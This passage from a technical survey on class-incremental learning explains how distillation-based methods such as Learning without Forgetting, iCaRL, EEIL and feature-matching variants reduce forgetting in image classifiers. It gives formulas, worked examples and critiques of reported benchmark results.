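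Their experiments with handwritten digits show how much information soft targets can carry. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's outputs at T = 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. The student got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, mostly because its output for 3 was consistently too low. After they added 3.5 to that output, it got only 14 wrong, so it recognised 98.6% of the test 3s without having trained on any. A student trained only on 7s and 8s had an error rate of 47.3% over all ten digits, which fell to 13.2% after a similar correction.

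This experiment differs in two important ways from the situation of a network that has lost its old data, so the result is less encouraging than it looks. First, Hinton and colleagues chose the corrections using the test set, which contains the missing digits. Second, their teacher had learned all ten digits, including the ones in the student's training pictures. In class-incremental learning, the teacher must provide targets for pictures of new classes it was not trained on.

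### Learning without Forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, applied distillation to a network that must learn a new task without any of its old data. They divide the weights into θ_s, which all tasks share, θ_o, the output weights for the old task, and θ_n, the output weights for the new one. The procedure is:

1. Run every new picture through the old network and record its probabilities for the old classes, y_o.
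2. Add outputs for the new classes, with random weights θ_n.
3. Freeze θ_s and θ_o and train θ_n alone until it stops improving. This is the warm-up.
4. Train all the weights together on the new pictures.

The loss in the last stage is

λ_o · L_old + L_new + R

L_new is the ordinary cross-entropy on the new labels, and R is weight decay. λ_o sets how much the old outputs matter, and is usually 1. L_old is the distillation loss, summed over the old classes:

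L_old = −Σ_i y′_o(i) · log ŷ′_o(i)

Here y_o(i) is the recorded probability of old class i and ŷ_o(i) is the current one. The dash marks a probability softened by raising it to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the probabilities total one, which is equivalent to dividing the logits by T. Li and Hoiem use T = 2. Their paper also writes this loss as minus a cross-entropy, which has the wrong sign, so an implementation should follow the sum.

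The exact form of L_old matters little. Li and Hoiem tried other measures of the difference between outputs and found distillation only slightly better. Penalising changes to the weights worked less well because, they argue, many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output.

They tested each task with its own outputs, so this was task-incremental learning. The table gives accuracy on the old task after AlexNet, an early image network, had learned the new one:

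| Old task, then new task | Before the new task | Plain fine-tuning | Learning without Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then everyday objects | 57.0 | 55.3 | 56.2 | 56.9 |
| Places, then bird species | 51.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet, then handwritten digits | 57.1 | 47.0 | 49.8 | 57.0 |

In the first row, the new pictures resemble the old ones, and Learning without Forgetting loses less than a point. When the new pictures are digits, it loses seven points, while joint training loses almost none. Fine-tuning appears to cause fairly little forgetting here, partly because it also had the warm-up. Without the warm-up, fine-tuning on the birds reduced ImageNet accuracy to 42.5% instead of 50.9%, while Learning without Forgetting lost only 1.2 points.

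The method also did better than fine-tuning on the new task in four of the seven pairs tested with this network. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that preserving the old outputs keeps the network from overfitting the new images. Training takes only slightly longer than fine-tuning, because each new image passes through the shared layers once for both losses.

### Why it fails in class-incremental learning

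Rebuffi and colleagues adapted the method to a single classifier for all classes. They replaced softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, a function that converts one logit into a probability without reference to the others. Castro and colleagues ran this version on CIFAR-100 without exemplars and compared it with iCaRL, which uses the same kind of distillation along with 2,000 exemplars. The averages leave out the first step:

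| Classes per step | Number of steps | Distillation, no exemplars | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 9.6 | 54.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 29.5 | 57.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 40.4 | 60.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 47.6 | 62.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 52.9 | 61.8 |

Distillation without exemplars depends heavily on the number of steps, while iCaRL's accuracy changes much less.

Part of the explanation is that the new pictures contain little information about the old classes. The loss preserves the old network's behaviour only on the pictures used in training, and the digits in Li and Hoiem's tests are an extreme case, with almost no information about ImageNet. Some old classes fare worse than others. Javed and Shafait imagine an animal classifier in which one old class is whales and every other class, old or new, is a land animal. The old network gives "whale" a probability near zero on all the new pictures. The student therefore learns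 from thousands of targets never to answer "whale", and it is given no pictures of whales.

The old outputs also don't compare old classes with new ones. Suppose the old network knows cats and dogs, and the new class is horses. For a picture of a horse, the teacher might give dog 0.7 and cat 0.3. This target helps preserve the difference between dogs and cats, but it doesn't specify how high the horse logit should be on a picture of a dog. The training set contains no dog pictures, so nothing prevents the network from calling a dog a horse.

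Li and Hoiem's distillation loss also doesn't penalize lowering all the old logits by the same amount, because their softmax covers only the old classes and its probabilities stay the same. If training on horses lowers old logits of 2, 1 and 0 to −1, −2 and −3, the loss doesn't change, even though the old classes now score lower than almost any new one. This does no harm when each task has its own outputs, but it matters when all classes compete. The sigmoid version avoids this problem because it matches each output separately.

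Errors also pass from one teacher to the next. Li and Hoiem use the latest network to record the old outputs again before every new task, so the teacher in the tenth step has already been through eight rounds of imitation. As a rough illustration, if each round preserved 95% of what the network knew about the first classes, 95% would remain after one round, 63% after nine and 8% after 49. The tests with 50, 10 and 2 classes per step involve one, nine and 49 rounds respectively.

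Belouadah, Popescu and Kanellos (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks*, measured where the errors go. They trained a network with distillation and no exemplars on CIFAR-100 in ten steps, and divided the test pictures of old classes by the label they received:

| Label given to old-class pictures | After step 2 | After step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct class | 57.3% | 17.7% |
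| Another old class | 8.0% | 46.0% |
| A new class | 34.7% | 36.2% |

The network's preference for new classes made it mislabel about a third of the old pictures in both steps. Confusion among the old classes grew, however, as one would expect if each teacher copies the mistakes of the last. Some of this growth occurred because there are 90 old classes to confuse after the tenth step and only ten after the second. But of the old pictures that the network assigned to an old class, it got 88% right after the second step and 28% after the tenth. Rebuffi and colleagues' jointly trained network was right about 69% of the time with all 100 classes to choose from, so the number of classes can't explain most of the drop.

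Distillation is still much better than no protection. In the same study, it raised average top-5 accuracy over ten steps from 21.3% to 79.5% on CIFAR-100, and from 20.6% to 45.3% on ImageNet-1000. Freezing the feature extractor after the first step gave 73.1% on CIFAR-100 and 74.0% on ImageNet-1000. A frozen network is therefore a better starting point than distillation when there are no exemplars and the first group contains 100 varied classes, as in that ImageNet test.

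### Whether it still helps with exemplars

Stored pictures remove much of the original reason for distillation, because the network can now learn old classes from real examples and compare them directly with new ones. Rebuffi and colleagues tested whether distillation still adds anything by switching it off in iCaRL and keeping the exemplars. They did this with iCaRL's usual nearest-average rule and again with the network's own outputs. The table gives average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100:

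| Classes per step | Nearest average, with distillation | Nearest average, without | Own outputs, with distillation | Own outputs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 57.6 | 36.6 | 57.0 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 59.9 | 59.3 | 58.1 |
| 20 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 65.6 | 60.5 |
| 50 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 61.5 |

With the usual classification rule, distillation makes little difference at two classes per step and adds three to four points when steps contain more classes. With the network's own outputs, it lowers accuracy by 20 points at two classes per step and raises it by almost seven at fifty. Over many rounds of distillation, the features seem to degrade much less than the classification layer does.

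iCaRL's loss may contribute to this because it takes the targets for the old outputs from the old network rather than the true label, even for stored pictures of old classes. If the old network misclassifies a stored picture, the new one learns to repeat the mistake, while the network without distillation can learn the correct answer from the label. Such errors can accumulate over fifty steps.

Javed and Shafait found that a higher temperature removes most of the damage. In their version of iCaRL, with softmax outputs, T = 3 and two classes per step, the network's own outputs averaged 58.2% and the nearest-average rule 57.8%. Temperatures from 3 to 10 worked about equally well. They changed both the output function and the temperature, so the comparison with 36.6% doesn't isolate the effect of either. But 58.2% is slightly above what Rebuffi and colleagues got without distillation, which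 suggests that the 20-point loss came from how iCaRL distils and isn't inevitable.

Javed and Shafait go further and credit iCaRL's success mainly to distillation, because they found that neither herding nor the nearest-average rule is essential. They don't report the more direct test of removing distillation, and the table above doesn't support giving it most of the credit. With ten classes per step, distillation adds about four points to a system that scores 59.9% without it.

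Belouadah and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared iCaRL with a version that keeps the exemplars and nearest-average rule but drops distillation. In ten steps on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 exemplars, iCaRL averaged 66.5% top-5 accuracy and the version without distillation averaged 85.1%. On ImageNet-1000 with 20,000 exemplars, the figures were 79.3% and 81.4%.

The CIFAR-100 gap is probably too large to blame on distillation. The two systems used different code and training settings. The study's figure for distillation with no exemplars, from a third set of code, is 79.5%, and adding 1,000 exemplars is unlikely to lower that by 13 points. The ImageNet gap is smaller and more believable. BiC, which combines distillation with a correction for new-class bias, was the best method on both datasets in the same ten-step tests. It scored 88.8% on CIFAR-100, against 86.4% for the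 best method without distillation. With 50 steps and only 250 exemplars, BiC fell to 19.6% while the other method scored 57.9%, but Belouadah and colleagues trace this to BiC's correction, which needs some of the exemplars for validation.

A test in which the network sees each new picture only once gives some idea of how memory size matters. Nagata, Ono and Hotta (2024), in *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting in Online Class Incremental Learning Using Self-Distillation*, report these final accuracies for CIFAR-100 in ten steps:

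| Exemplars in total | Plain replay | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 16.4 |
| 2,000 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| 5,000 | 20.6 | 19.1 |

Learning without Forgetting scored 12.9% with no exemplars, about the same as plain replay with 1,000 exemplars. iCaRL's lead over plain replay disappears as the memory grows. iCaRL also classifies differently, so distillation may not account for all of its lead.

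Subedi's 2026 experiments, described earlier, also suggest that distillation modestly improves final accuracy. For a system with exemplars, distillation is worth including when each step adds many classes or the memory is small. If classes arrive one or two at a time, distillation should first be compared, at different temperatures, with plain replay.

### Matching features instead of outputs

Distillation can use targets other than the old network's final probabilities. Later methods match intermediate outputs from earlier in the network, which constrains the feature extractor more directly.

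LUCIR, which Hou and colleagues published in 2019, matches the new network's features to the old network's just before the classification layer. For each picture, its loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new feature vectors. If the old features are (3, 4) and the new ones are (6, 8), the angle and the loss are both zero. If the new ones are (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is 0.04. The loss therefore penalizes changes in the vector's direction but not in its length. LUCIR also uses a cosine-based classification layer and a term that pushes old and new classes apart, so its results don't reflect feature matching alone.

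PODNet extends the matching to intermediate layers. Each of these layers outputs a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly the network detected some pattern at each position in the picture. PODNet matches only the row and column totals of each map, because matching every number would leave little room to learn. For example, a map with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same totals as one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the network can switch between them without penalty. *PODNet* (2020) describes this pooling as a balance between forgetting less and learning new classes, and aims the method at long runs of small steps.

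Adaptive Feature Consolidation keeps the full maps but protects some more than others. Kang, Park and Han (2022), in *Class-Incremental Learning by Knowledge Distillation with Adaptive Feature Consolidation*, start from the approximation that a small change in a map changes the loss by the gradient times the change. A map with large gradients is therefore risky to alter. At the end of each step, the method averages the squared size of each map's gradient over the current data and the exemplars, and divides by the mean for that layer. This gives the map's importance, I. In the next step, the loss includes

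Σ I · ‖new map − old map‖²

summed over all the maps and layers it protects. If one map has four times the importance of another, the same change to it costs four times as much.

Elastic weight consolidation uses squared gradients similarly, but for weights instead of maps, so Liu and Chang's objection about confidently classified pictures may apply here too. Dividing by the layer's mean restores the overall scale, but a few badly classified pictures could still determine which maps count as important.

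Kang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100, starting with 50 classes and storing 20 exemplars per class. Average incremental accuracy was:

| Method | What it matches | 1 class per step | 5 per step | 10 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | Class outputs | 44.2 | 53.8 | 58.1 |
| LUCIR | Direction of the final features | 49.3 | 61.2 | 64.0 |
| PODNet | Row and column totals of maps | 58.0 | 63.2 | 64.8 |
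| Adaptive Feature Consolidation | Maps weighted by importance | 62.2 | 65.0 | 66.5 |

The differences are largest when classes arrive one at a time. Choosing what to match matters more than matching a lot. In the one-class test, weighting all maps equally scored 40.8%, the same as no distillation, while weighting them by importance scored 62.2%. That is a surprisingly large gain from weights alone, and the penalty's overall strength may have suited the weighted version better.

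Starting with half the classes favours methods that limit change, as all of these do. Kang and colleagues also tried starting with only 20 classes and adding 80 more one at a time. Adaptive Feature Consolidation's lead over iCaRL shrank from 18 points to 12, and LUCIR's from five points to less than one. Much of LUCIR's advantage in this test therefore seems to depend on starting with many classes.

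A further experiment shows that new pictures help distillation when very few old ones are available, though they are a poor substitute for old ones. With five exemplars per class, Adaptive Feature Consolidation averaged 40.4% when it matched maps only on the exemplars and 44.7% when it also used the new pictures. With 50 exemplars per class, both versions scored 65.1%.

### Storing the teacher's answers

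Dark Experience Replay doesn't need a copy of the old network. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, store the network's logits along with each exemplar and later train the network to reproduce them. The added loss is

α · (mean of ‖stored logits − current logits‖² over the replayed pictures)

where α sets its strength. Matching logits directly is what distillation at a very high temperature amounts to, as Hinton and colleagues showed. For 100 classes, the logits take 400 bytes per picture at four bytes each, which adds 13% to the size of an uncompressed CIFAR picture.

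The method saves logits throughout training, so it doesn't need marked boundaries between steps. This makes it suitable for streams in which the classes change gradually. Buzzega and colleagues report that it outperformed established methods on standard benchmarks and on MNIST-360, a test they designed for data without clear steps.

Because the stored logits stay fixed, they don't pick up errors from later networks, as the targets do when each step uses a new teacher. But some come from a network that was still learning the class, and their errors stay fixed too. The stored logits also don't show how an old picture compares with classes that arrived later. The network has to learn that from labels, by replaying old pictures alongside new ones.

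## Running a full incremental step: iCaRL and the cross-distilled loss

iCaRL and End-to-End Incremental Learning, which later papers shorten to EEIL, both train on a mixture of new pictures and exemplars and use the previous network as a teacher. They differ in their loss functions, in what happens after the main round of training, and in how they get from features to a class.

### One step of iCaRL

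Take the tenth step on CIFAR-100, with ten classes per step and 2,000 exemplars. The network knows 90 classes and the memory holds 22 pictures of each. The procedure of Rebuffi and colleagues is:

1. Merge the 5,000 new pictures with the 1,980 stored ones.
2. Run all 6,980 pictures through the network as it stands, and record its outputs for the 90 old classes.
3. Add ten outputs for the new classes and train all the weights on the merged set.
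4. Cut each old class to 20 exemplars, and choose 20 for each new class by herding.
5. Compute the mean features of each class's exemplars with the newly trained feature extractor. To classify a picture, find the class whose mean is closest to the picture's features.

The second step has to come before any training because the recorded outputs are the only thing the new network gets from its teacher. They total 628,200 numbers, or about 2.5 MB at four bytes each.

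The classification layer has a separate sigmoid for each class:

g_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

For one picture, the loss is

−Σ_k [t_k · log g_k + (1 − t_k) · log(1 − g_k)]

summed over all 100 classes, where t_k is the target for class k. For a new class, the target comes from the label: 1 if it is the correct class and 0 if not. This part is the classification loss. For an old class the target is the recorded output, and this part is the distillation loss. With two old classes and one new one, the targets might look like this:

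| Picture | Cat (old) | Dog (old) | Horse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New picture of a horse | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Stored picture of a dog | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |

The gradient on each logit is g_k − t_k. Suppose training has pushed the dog output on the horse picture down from its target of 0.30 to 0.20. The gradient is then −0.10, so the next update raises the output. Under an ordinary softmax loss, the same picture would keep pushing the dog output towards zero.

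The stored dog's label enters the loss only as "not a horse", since the target of 0.80 for "dog" comes from the old network.

Rebuffi and colleagues train for 70 passes through the data on CIFAR-100. The learning rate starts at 2.0 and drops to 0.4 after 49 passes and to 0.08 after 63. On ImageNet they use 60 passes and divide the rate by five after 20, 30, 40 and 50. They admit that 2.0 looks large and think it works because of the sigmoid loss. Replacing the sigmoids with softmax would therefore probably require a smaller rate.

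### Why iCaRL classifies by class means

After training, iCaRL classifies a picture by finding the closest class mean rather than using the classification layer. It scales every feature vector to length 1, averages the vectors of each class's exemplars, and scales the average to length 1 as well. At length 1, the closest mean is also the one with the largest dot product μ_k · φ(x). The means therefore work like the weights of a classification layer, except that iCaRL calculates them from stored pictures instead of learning them by gradient descent.

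The difference matters when the features change. Suppose a network has two features, with cats at (1, 0) and dogs at (0, 1), and each class's weights point in the same direction as its features. Training on a new group then rotates the features, moving cats to (0.6, 0.8) and dogs to (−0.8, 0.6). If the weights stay fixed, a cat gets a cat logit of 0.6 and a dog logit of 0.8, so the network classifies it as a dog. iCaRL recomputes the class means from the exemplars, so the means move with the features. The new cat mean is (0.6, 0.8), and the same cat scores 1 for cat and 0 for dog.

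Rebuffi and colleagues isolated this effect in the comparison described earlier, classifying with either class means or the network's own outputs. With two classes per step, class means reached 57.0% accuracy and the network's outputs reached 36.6%. With fifty, the figures were 68.6% and 68.2%. This fits the explanation, since the features are updated 49 times with two classes per step and only once with fifty.

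But this explanation is probably incomplete. In a real step, training on the exemplars also updates the old weights. And without distillation, the class means led by only 0.6 points with two classes per step, but by 3.8 with fifty. If outdated weights were the main problem, the lead should have been largest with two classes per step, where the features change most often. So most of the 20-point gap seems to depend on how iCaRL's distillation loss treats the old outputs. The class means avoid that damage, though its exact cause is unclear.

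A mean of 20 exemplars is an estimate of the true class mean. Rebuffi and colleagues measured how much this affects accuracy by recomputing the means from all the training pictures, which a real system could not do. Accuracy rose from 57.0% to 59.3% with two classes per step, and by half a point or less with ten or more. With ten classes per step, about 1,000 exemplars in total were enough to come close to the accuracy of the true means. Accuracy kept improving with more exemplars for both kinds of mean, probably because the extra pictures also help to train the features.

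### The cross-distilled loss

Castro and colleagues kept the network's own outputs and tried to train them better. In EEIL, each new group of classes gets a classification layer of its own, attached to the same feature extractor. At test time, one softmax covers the logits of all the layers. The loss is

L = L_C + L_D1 + L_D2 + … + L_DF

where F is the number of classification layers that hold old classes. L_C is the ordinary cross-entropy over all classes, old and new. Each of the other terms is a distillation loss for one old layer:

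L_Df = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_j p′_ij · log q′_ij

The sums run over the N pictures and over the classes of layer f. Here p′ is the old network's probability for a class and q′ is the current network's, both softened with a temperature of 2.

The paper's notation is loose here, and an implementation that followed it literally would fail. It defines p′ as a softened version of p, but p is the true label in the formula for L_C. A label consists of zeros and ones, which stay the same when raised to any positive power, so the distillation terms would contain nothing from the old network. A new picture would contribute nothing to these terms, since its label is zero for every old class. The paper's description of the training procedure makes clear that the distillation targets come from the logits the old network produces for each picture.

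#### One picture in the third step

Suppose the first group was cats and dogs, the second was horses and sheep, and the third is cars and trains. The network now has two old layers and one new one. Before training, the system runs a new picture of a train through the old network and records the logits from both old layers. The table shows these logits and the new network's logits partway through training. The numbers are invented.

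| Layer | Old network's logits | Softened target | Current logits | Current softened output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 1, 0 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Horse, sheep | 2, 0 | 0.73, 0.27 | 1, 0 | 0.62, 0.38 |
| Car, train | none | none | 0, 2 | not used |

The first distillation loss is 0.69 and the second is 0.61. For the cross-entropy, softmax over all six current logits gives "train" a probability of 0.52, so the loss is 0.65. The total loss is 1.95. Neither distillation loss can reach zero, because the targets are uncertain. The two losses are lowest, at 0.66 and 0.58, when the network matches the old outputs exactly.

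A stored picture of a dog goes through the same calculation, with "dog" as its label in the cross-entropy. Unlike iCaRL, EEIL therefore trains the network on the true label of every exemplar, so the network can correct an old mistake instead of only copying it.

Each distillation term compares only classes that arrived together, so raising the horse and sheep logits by the same amount would leave both terms unchanged, even though it could cause many cats to be classified as horses. Only the cross-entropy on exemplars constrains the logits of one group relative to another. The formula also weights every term equally, and by the fiftieth step of a test with two classes per step, there are 49 distillation terms and one cross-entropy term. The balance between old and new may therefore shift as layers accumulate.

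### The four stages of a step

1. **Build the training set.** Merge the new pictures with the exemplars, and record the old network's logits for every picture. Each picture then has one label and F distillation targets.
2. **Train.** Update all the weights with the cross-distilled loss for 40 passes. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops to a tenth of its value every ten passes.
3. **Fine-tune on balanced data.** Keep only as many pictures of each new class as there are exemplars of each old one, choosing them by herding. Train for another 30 passes, starting at a learning rate of 0.01 and reducing it in the same way.
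4. **Update the memory.** Drop exemplars from the end of each old class's list and add exemplars of the new classes.

With ten classes per step on CIFAR-100, the third stage of the tenth step uses 22 pictures from each of the 100 classes, or 2,200 of the 6,980 pictures from the second stage. The new classes lose almost all their data, so the network could forget some of what it has just learned about them. To prevent this, Castro and colleagues add a temporary distillation term for the new classification layer. The teacher for this term has to be the network from the end of the second stage, since no earlier network was trained on these classes.

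Masana and colleagues point out that the network may overfit the exemplars during balanced fine-tuning if they represent their classes poorly. The low learning rate and data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each picture, both limit this risk.

Castro and colleagues augment the data in the second and third stages. For every CIFAR-100 picture, they make one copy with altered brightness and one with altered contrast. They add a random crop of each of these three pictures, then a mirror image of all six. This turns each picture into 12, so 22 exemplars become 264. On ImageNet, they only add a mirror image of each picture and apply random changes to both.

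### EEIL against iCaRL

Castro and colleagues ran both methods on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 exemplars and the same five class orders. These averages leave out the first step:

| Classes per step | EEIL | iCaRL | iCaRL, own outputs | p-value, EEIL against iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.8 | 54.1 | 34.9 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 63.4 | 57.8 | 48.4 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 63.6 | 60.5 | 55.8 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 63.7 | 62.0 | 60.4 | 0.0077 |
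| 50 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 0.9886 |

EEIL leads by almost ten points with two classes per step, and its lead shrinks as the number of classes per step grows. Like the version of iCaRL in the fourth column, EEIL classifies with its own outputs, but it scores 29 points more than that version with two classes per step. A classification layer can therefore keep up with changing features over 49 updates if it is trained well enough.

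With fifty classes per step, EEIL scores a point lower than iCaRL. Castro and colleagues describe the two methods as similar, based on a p-value of 0.9886, but that seems to be a misreading. Over five runs, the methods differ by a point and each varies by only 0.3 or 0.4 points, so a paired test should give a small p-value. A value so close to 1 suggests a one-sided test of whether EEIL is better. The same test in the other direction would give about 0.011, which is fairly good evidence that iCaRL was better. Castro and colleagues attribute EEIL's lower score to the imbalance in the training set, which has 12.5 times as many new pictures as old ones.

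A larger memory increases EEIL's lead when each step adds many classes. Going from 50 to 100 exemplars per class increases the lead from 2.7 to 4.8 points with ten classes per step, and from 1.4 to 3.3 points with 20.

On ImageNet, average top-5 accuracy was:

| Test | EEIL | iCaRL | iCaRL, own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes, 10 per step | 90.4 | 85.0 | 83.5 |
| 1,000 classes, 100 per step | 69.4 | 62.5 | 46.1 |

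Each of these results comes from a single run, so we can't tell how much they depend on the class order. The leads of 5.4 and 6.9 points are still large compared with the variation on CIFAR-100, where the standard deviation was at most 2.6 points.

Castro and colleagues attribute the good result with 100 classes per step to a better balance of old and new pictures than on CIFAR-100. This holds for the totals, about 128,000 new pictures to 20,000 exemplars (a ratio of 6.4), but not for individual classes by the last step, when each new class has about 1,280 pictures and each old one has 22.

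They also compared EEIL with gradient episodic memory (GEM), the method that A-GEM simplifies. In a task-incremental test with five classes per step and 200 stored pictures, EEIL reached a final accuracy of 77.9% and GEM reached 48.0%. With 5,120 stored pictures, the scores were 90.7% and 67.8%. The comparison is uneven if GEM ran in its usual setting, where the network sees each new picture only once.

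#### Similar classes

Castro and colleagues suspected that class means would work badly when classes look alike. Faces, for instance, have similar features, so their means lie close together. A trained classification layer can learn to focus on the small differences. They tested this on ten kinds of vehicle from CIFAR-100, learned two at a time with 200 exemplars. EEIL averaged 73.3% accuracy and iCaRL 47.5%. EEIL was also more accurate on 120 dog breeds from ImageNet, by a somewhat smaller margin.

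The vehicle test doesn't support their explanation, though. iCaRL did about as badly with its own outputs as with class means, so the class means can't explain its poor result. Masana and colleagues later ran both methods on real faces, learning 1,000 people in 25 steps. EEIL did well for the first 13 steps and then declined. The two methods finished about level, and plain replay beat both.

### Where the gain comes from

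Castro and colleagues removed parts of EEIL to see what each one contributes. Average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was:

| Version | 5 classes per step | 10 per step | 20 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-distilled loss and exemplars only | 57.0 | 53.7 | 50.1 |
| With data augmentation | 59.2 | 57.9 | 57.2 |
| With balanced fine-tuning | 57.9 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| With both | 63.8 | 64.0 | 63.2 |
| iCaRL | 58.8 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
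| iCaRL, own outputs | 48.7 | 55.1 | 59.8 |

With ten classes per step, the loss alone gives 53.7% and the full method 64.0%. Augmentation alone adds 4.2 points and balanced fine-tuning 4.4, but together they add 10.3. One likely reason is that fine-tuning on a few pictures per class works better when augmentation makes those pictures more varied. Fine-tuning also helps more when each step adds more classes, with a gain of 0.9 points at five classes per step and 7.0 at twenty, as one would expect if it mainly corrects a bias towards the new classes.

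Neither addition is enough to beat iCaRL with ten or twenty classes per step. The results in the first table therefore show that EEIL as a whole beats Rebuffi and colleagues' published version of iCaRL in all but the largest groups, but not that the cross-distilled loss is better than iCaRL's loss. The fairest comparison of the losses is between the first and last rows, since both versions classify with the network's own outputs and neither uses balanced fine-tuning. The cross-distilled loss is 8.3 points ahead with five classes per step, 1.4 behind with ten and 9.7 behind with twenty. Even this comparison is rough, because the methods also differ in code and training settings.

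The methods also differ in how much they train on each picture. Both make 70 passes per step in total, but if each of EEIL's passes covers all 12 versions of every picture, a new picture enters training 480 times in the second stage alone, compared with 70 times in iCaRL. Castro and colleagues don't report results for iCaRL with their augmentation, iCaRL with balanced fine-tuning, or EEIL without distillation. Those three runs would make the loss's contribution much clearer.

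Masana and colleagues compared many methods in one framework. After ten steps on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 exemplars, plain replay had an accuracy of 37.9%, and adding a distillation loss like that of Learning without Forgetting lowered it to 30.8%. The added loss was not the full cross-distilled loss, but the drop makes it more likely that EEIL's results come more from augmentation and balanced fine-tuning than from its distillation terms.

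On CIFAR-100, in five steps of 20 classes, plain replay scored 40.9%, iCaRL 43.5% and EEIL 47.6%. EEIL's advantage over iCaRL therefore held up in a new implementation, at least on that dataset. On ImageNet, in 25 steps of 40 classes with 20 exemplars per class, iCaRL did better than EEIL, finishing at 30.2%, second only to BiC.

### An online version

Both methods need dozens of passes through each new group, which is too slow for a system that has to learn while people use it. He, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Learning In Online Scenario*, adapted the cross-distilled loss to a stream of pictures in which the network trains on each new picture only once. New pictures arrive in small blocks, of eight on CIFAR-100 and 16 on ImageNet. Each block leads to two updates:

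1. Train on the new pictures with a modified cross-distilled loss.
2. Pair the new pictures with an equal number of exemplars and train on both with ordinary cross-entropy.

The second update does the job of balanced fine-tuning, without waiting for the end of the step.

The modified loss is a weighted sum:

α · (distillation loss) + (1 − α) · (modified cross-entropy)

The weight α is the number of old classes divided by the total, so with 90 old classes and ten new ones it is 0.9. This avoids the unweighted sum of terms in the original. A single distillation loss covers all the old classes, which preserves comparisons between old groups as well as within them.

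The cross-entropy changes too. Before applying softmax, He and colleagues replace each old logit with a mixture:

β · (current logit) + (1 − β) · (old network's logit)

The accommodation ratio, β, is set to 0.5. If the old network gave "dog" a logit of 1 on a horse picture and training has pushed it down to −1, the loss uses their average, 0. The gradient that reaches the current logit is also multiplied by β, so each new picture pushes the old outputs down only half as hard. A higher β favours the new classes over the old ones.

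On CIFAR-100, He and colleagues report that their online method was more accurate at every step than iCaRL, EEIL and BiC, even though those methods made many passes over the data. On 100 ImageNet classes, EEIL was ahead in the second step and the online method afterwards. These results are surprising because training on each picture only once usually lowers accuracy a lot. In single-pass tests by Nagata and colleagues, iCaRL ended below 20% on CIFAR-100. The online result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

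He and colleagues also tested a more realistic stream, in which new pictures of old classes keep arriving. They used Food-101, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes, with ten exemplars per class. The network learned 20 dishes and then another 20:

| Test accuracy | Original loss | Full online method | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old dishes | 41.8 | 70.3 | 84.2 |
| New dishes | 71.0 | 64.0 | not given |

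The network gains 28 points on the old dishes and loses 7 on the new ones. The full method also updates its exemplars as pictures of old dishes arrive, so the new loss function may account for only part of the gain.

The rule for updating exemplars looks wrong as printed. It keeps a running mean of each class's features, and when a new picture lies closer to that mean than any exemplar does, the picture replaces the closest exemplar. This keeps the exemplar farthest from the mean in memory, when removing that one would make more sense. The complete system also periodically retrains offline on all the data collected so far, so it reduces the need for full retraining but doesn't eliminate it.

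### Use as baselines

Recent papers mostly use iCaRL and EEIL as reference points for newer methods. *Few-shot Class-incremental Fault Diagnosis by Preserving Class-Agnostic Knowledge with Dual-Granularity Representations* (2025) lists both among its "classical approaches". *Forget Forgetting* (2025) includes iCaRL among its baselines on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, along with plain replay. In tests on endoscopic images, *EndoCIL* (2025) found that replay methods, including iCaRL, generally did better than methods without exemplars, but that iCaRL trailed the best ones.

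EEIL and iCaRL often reach similar accuracy when each new class comes with only a few pictures. *Strategic Base Representation Learning via Feature Augmentations for Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2025) reports final accuracies of 22.1% for EEIL and 21.2% for iCaRL in one such test, and 19.6% and 17.2% in another. Balanced fine-tuning has less to correct in this setting because the new classes no longer have many more pictures than the old ones.

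Running iCaRL today requires a reimplementation, because Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues describe their published code as very outdated and recommend it only as an indication of how they wrote the method. Some reimplementations change the loss. Javed and Shafait's, for example, replaces the sigmoids with softmax. Before comparing a new method with a baseline called iCaRL, it's worth checking which loss the code uses and whether it classifies by class means.

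## Correcting the preference for the newest classes

Even with replay, each new class has far more pictures than each old one. When a network trained on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 learns the other 50 with 2,000 exemplars, it has 40 pictures of each old class and 500 of each new one, a ratio of 12.5. With ten classes per step, the ratio is 2.5 in the second step and almost 23 in the tenth. On ImageNet-1000, with 20,000 exemplars and 100 classes per step, the ratio is about 58 in the last step. A network trained on such data predicts the new classes too often. Balanced fine-tuning and nearest-mean classification both reduce this bias, and several other methods correct the classification layer or its loss directly.

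### How the imbalance changes the classification layer

In many networks, each logit also includes an offset, a constant b_k for each class:

z_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

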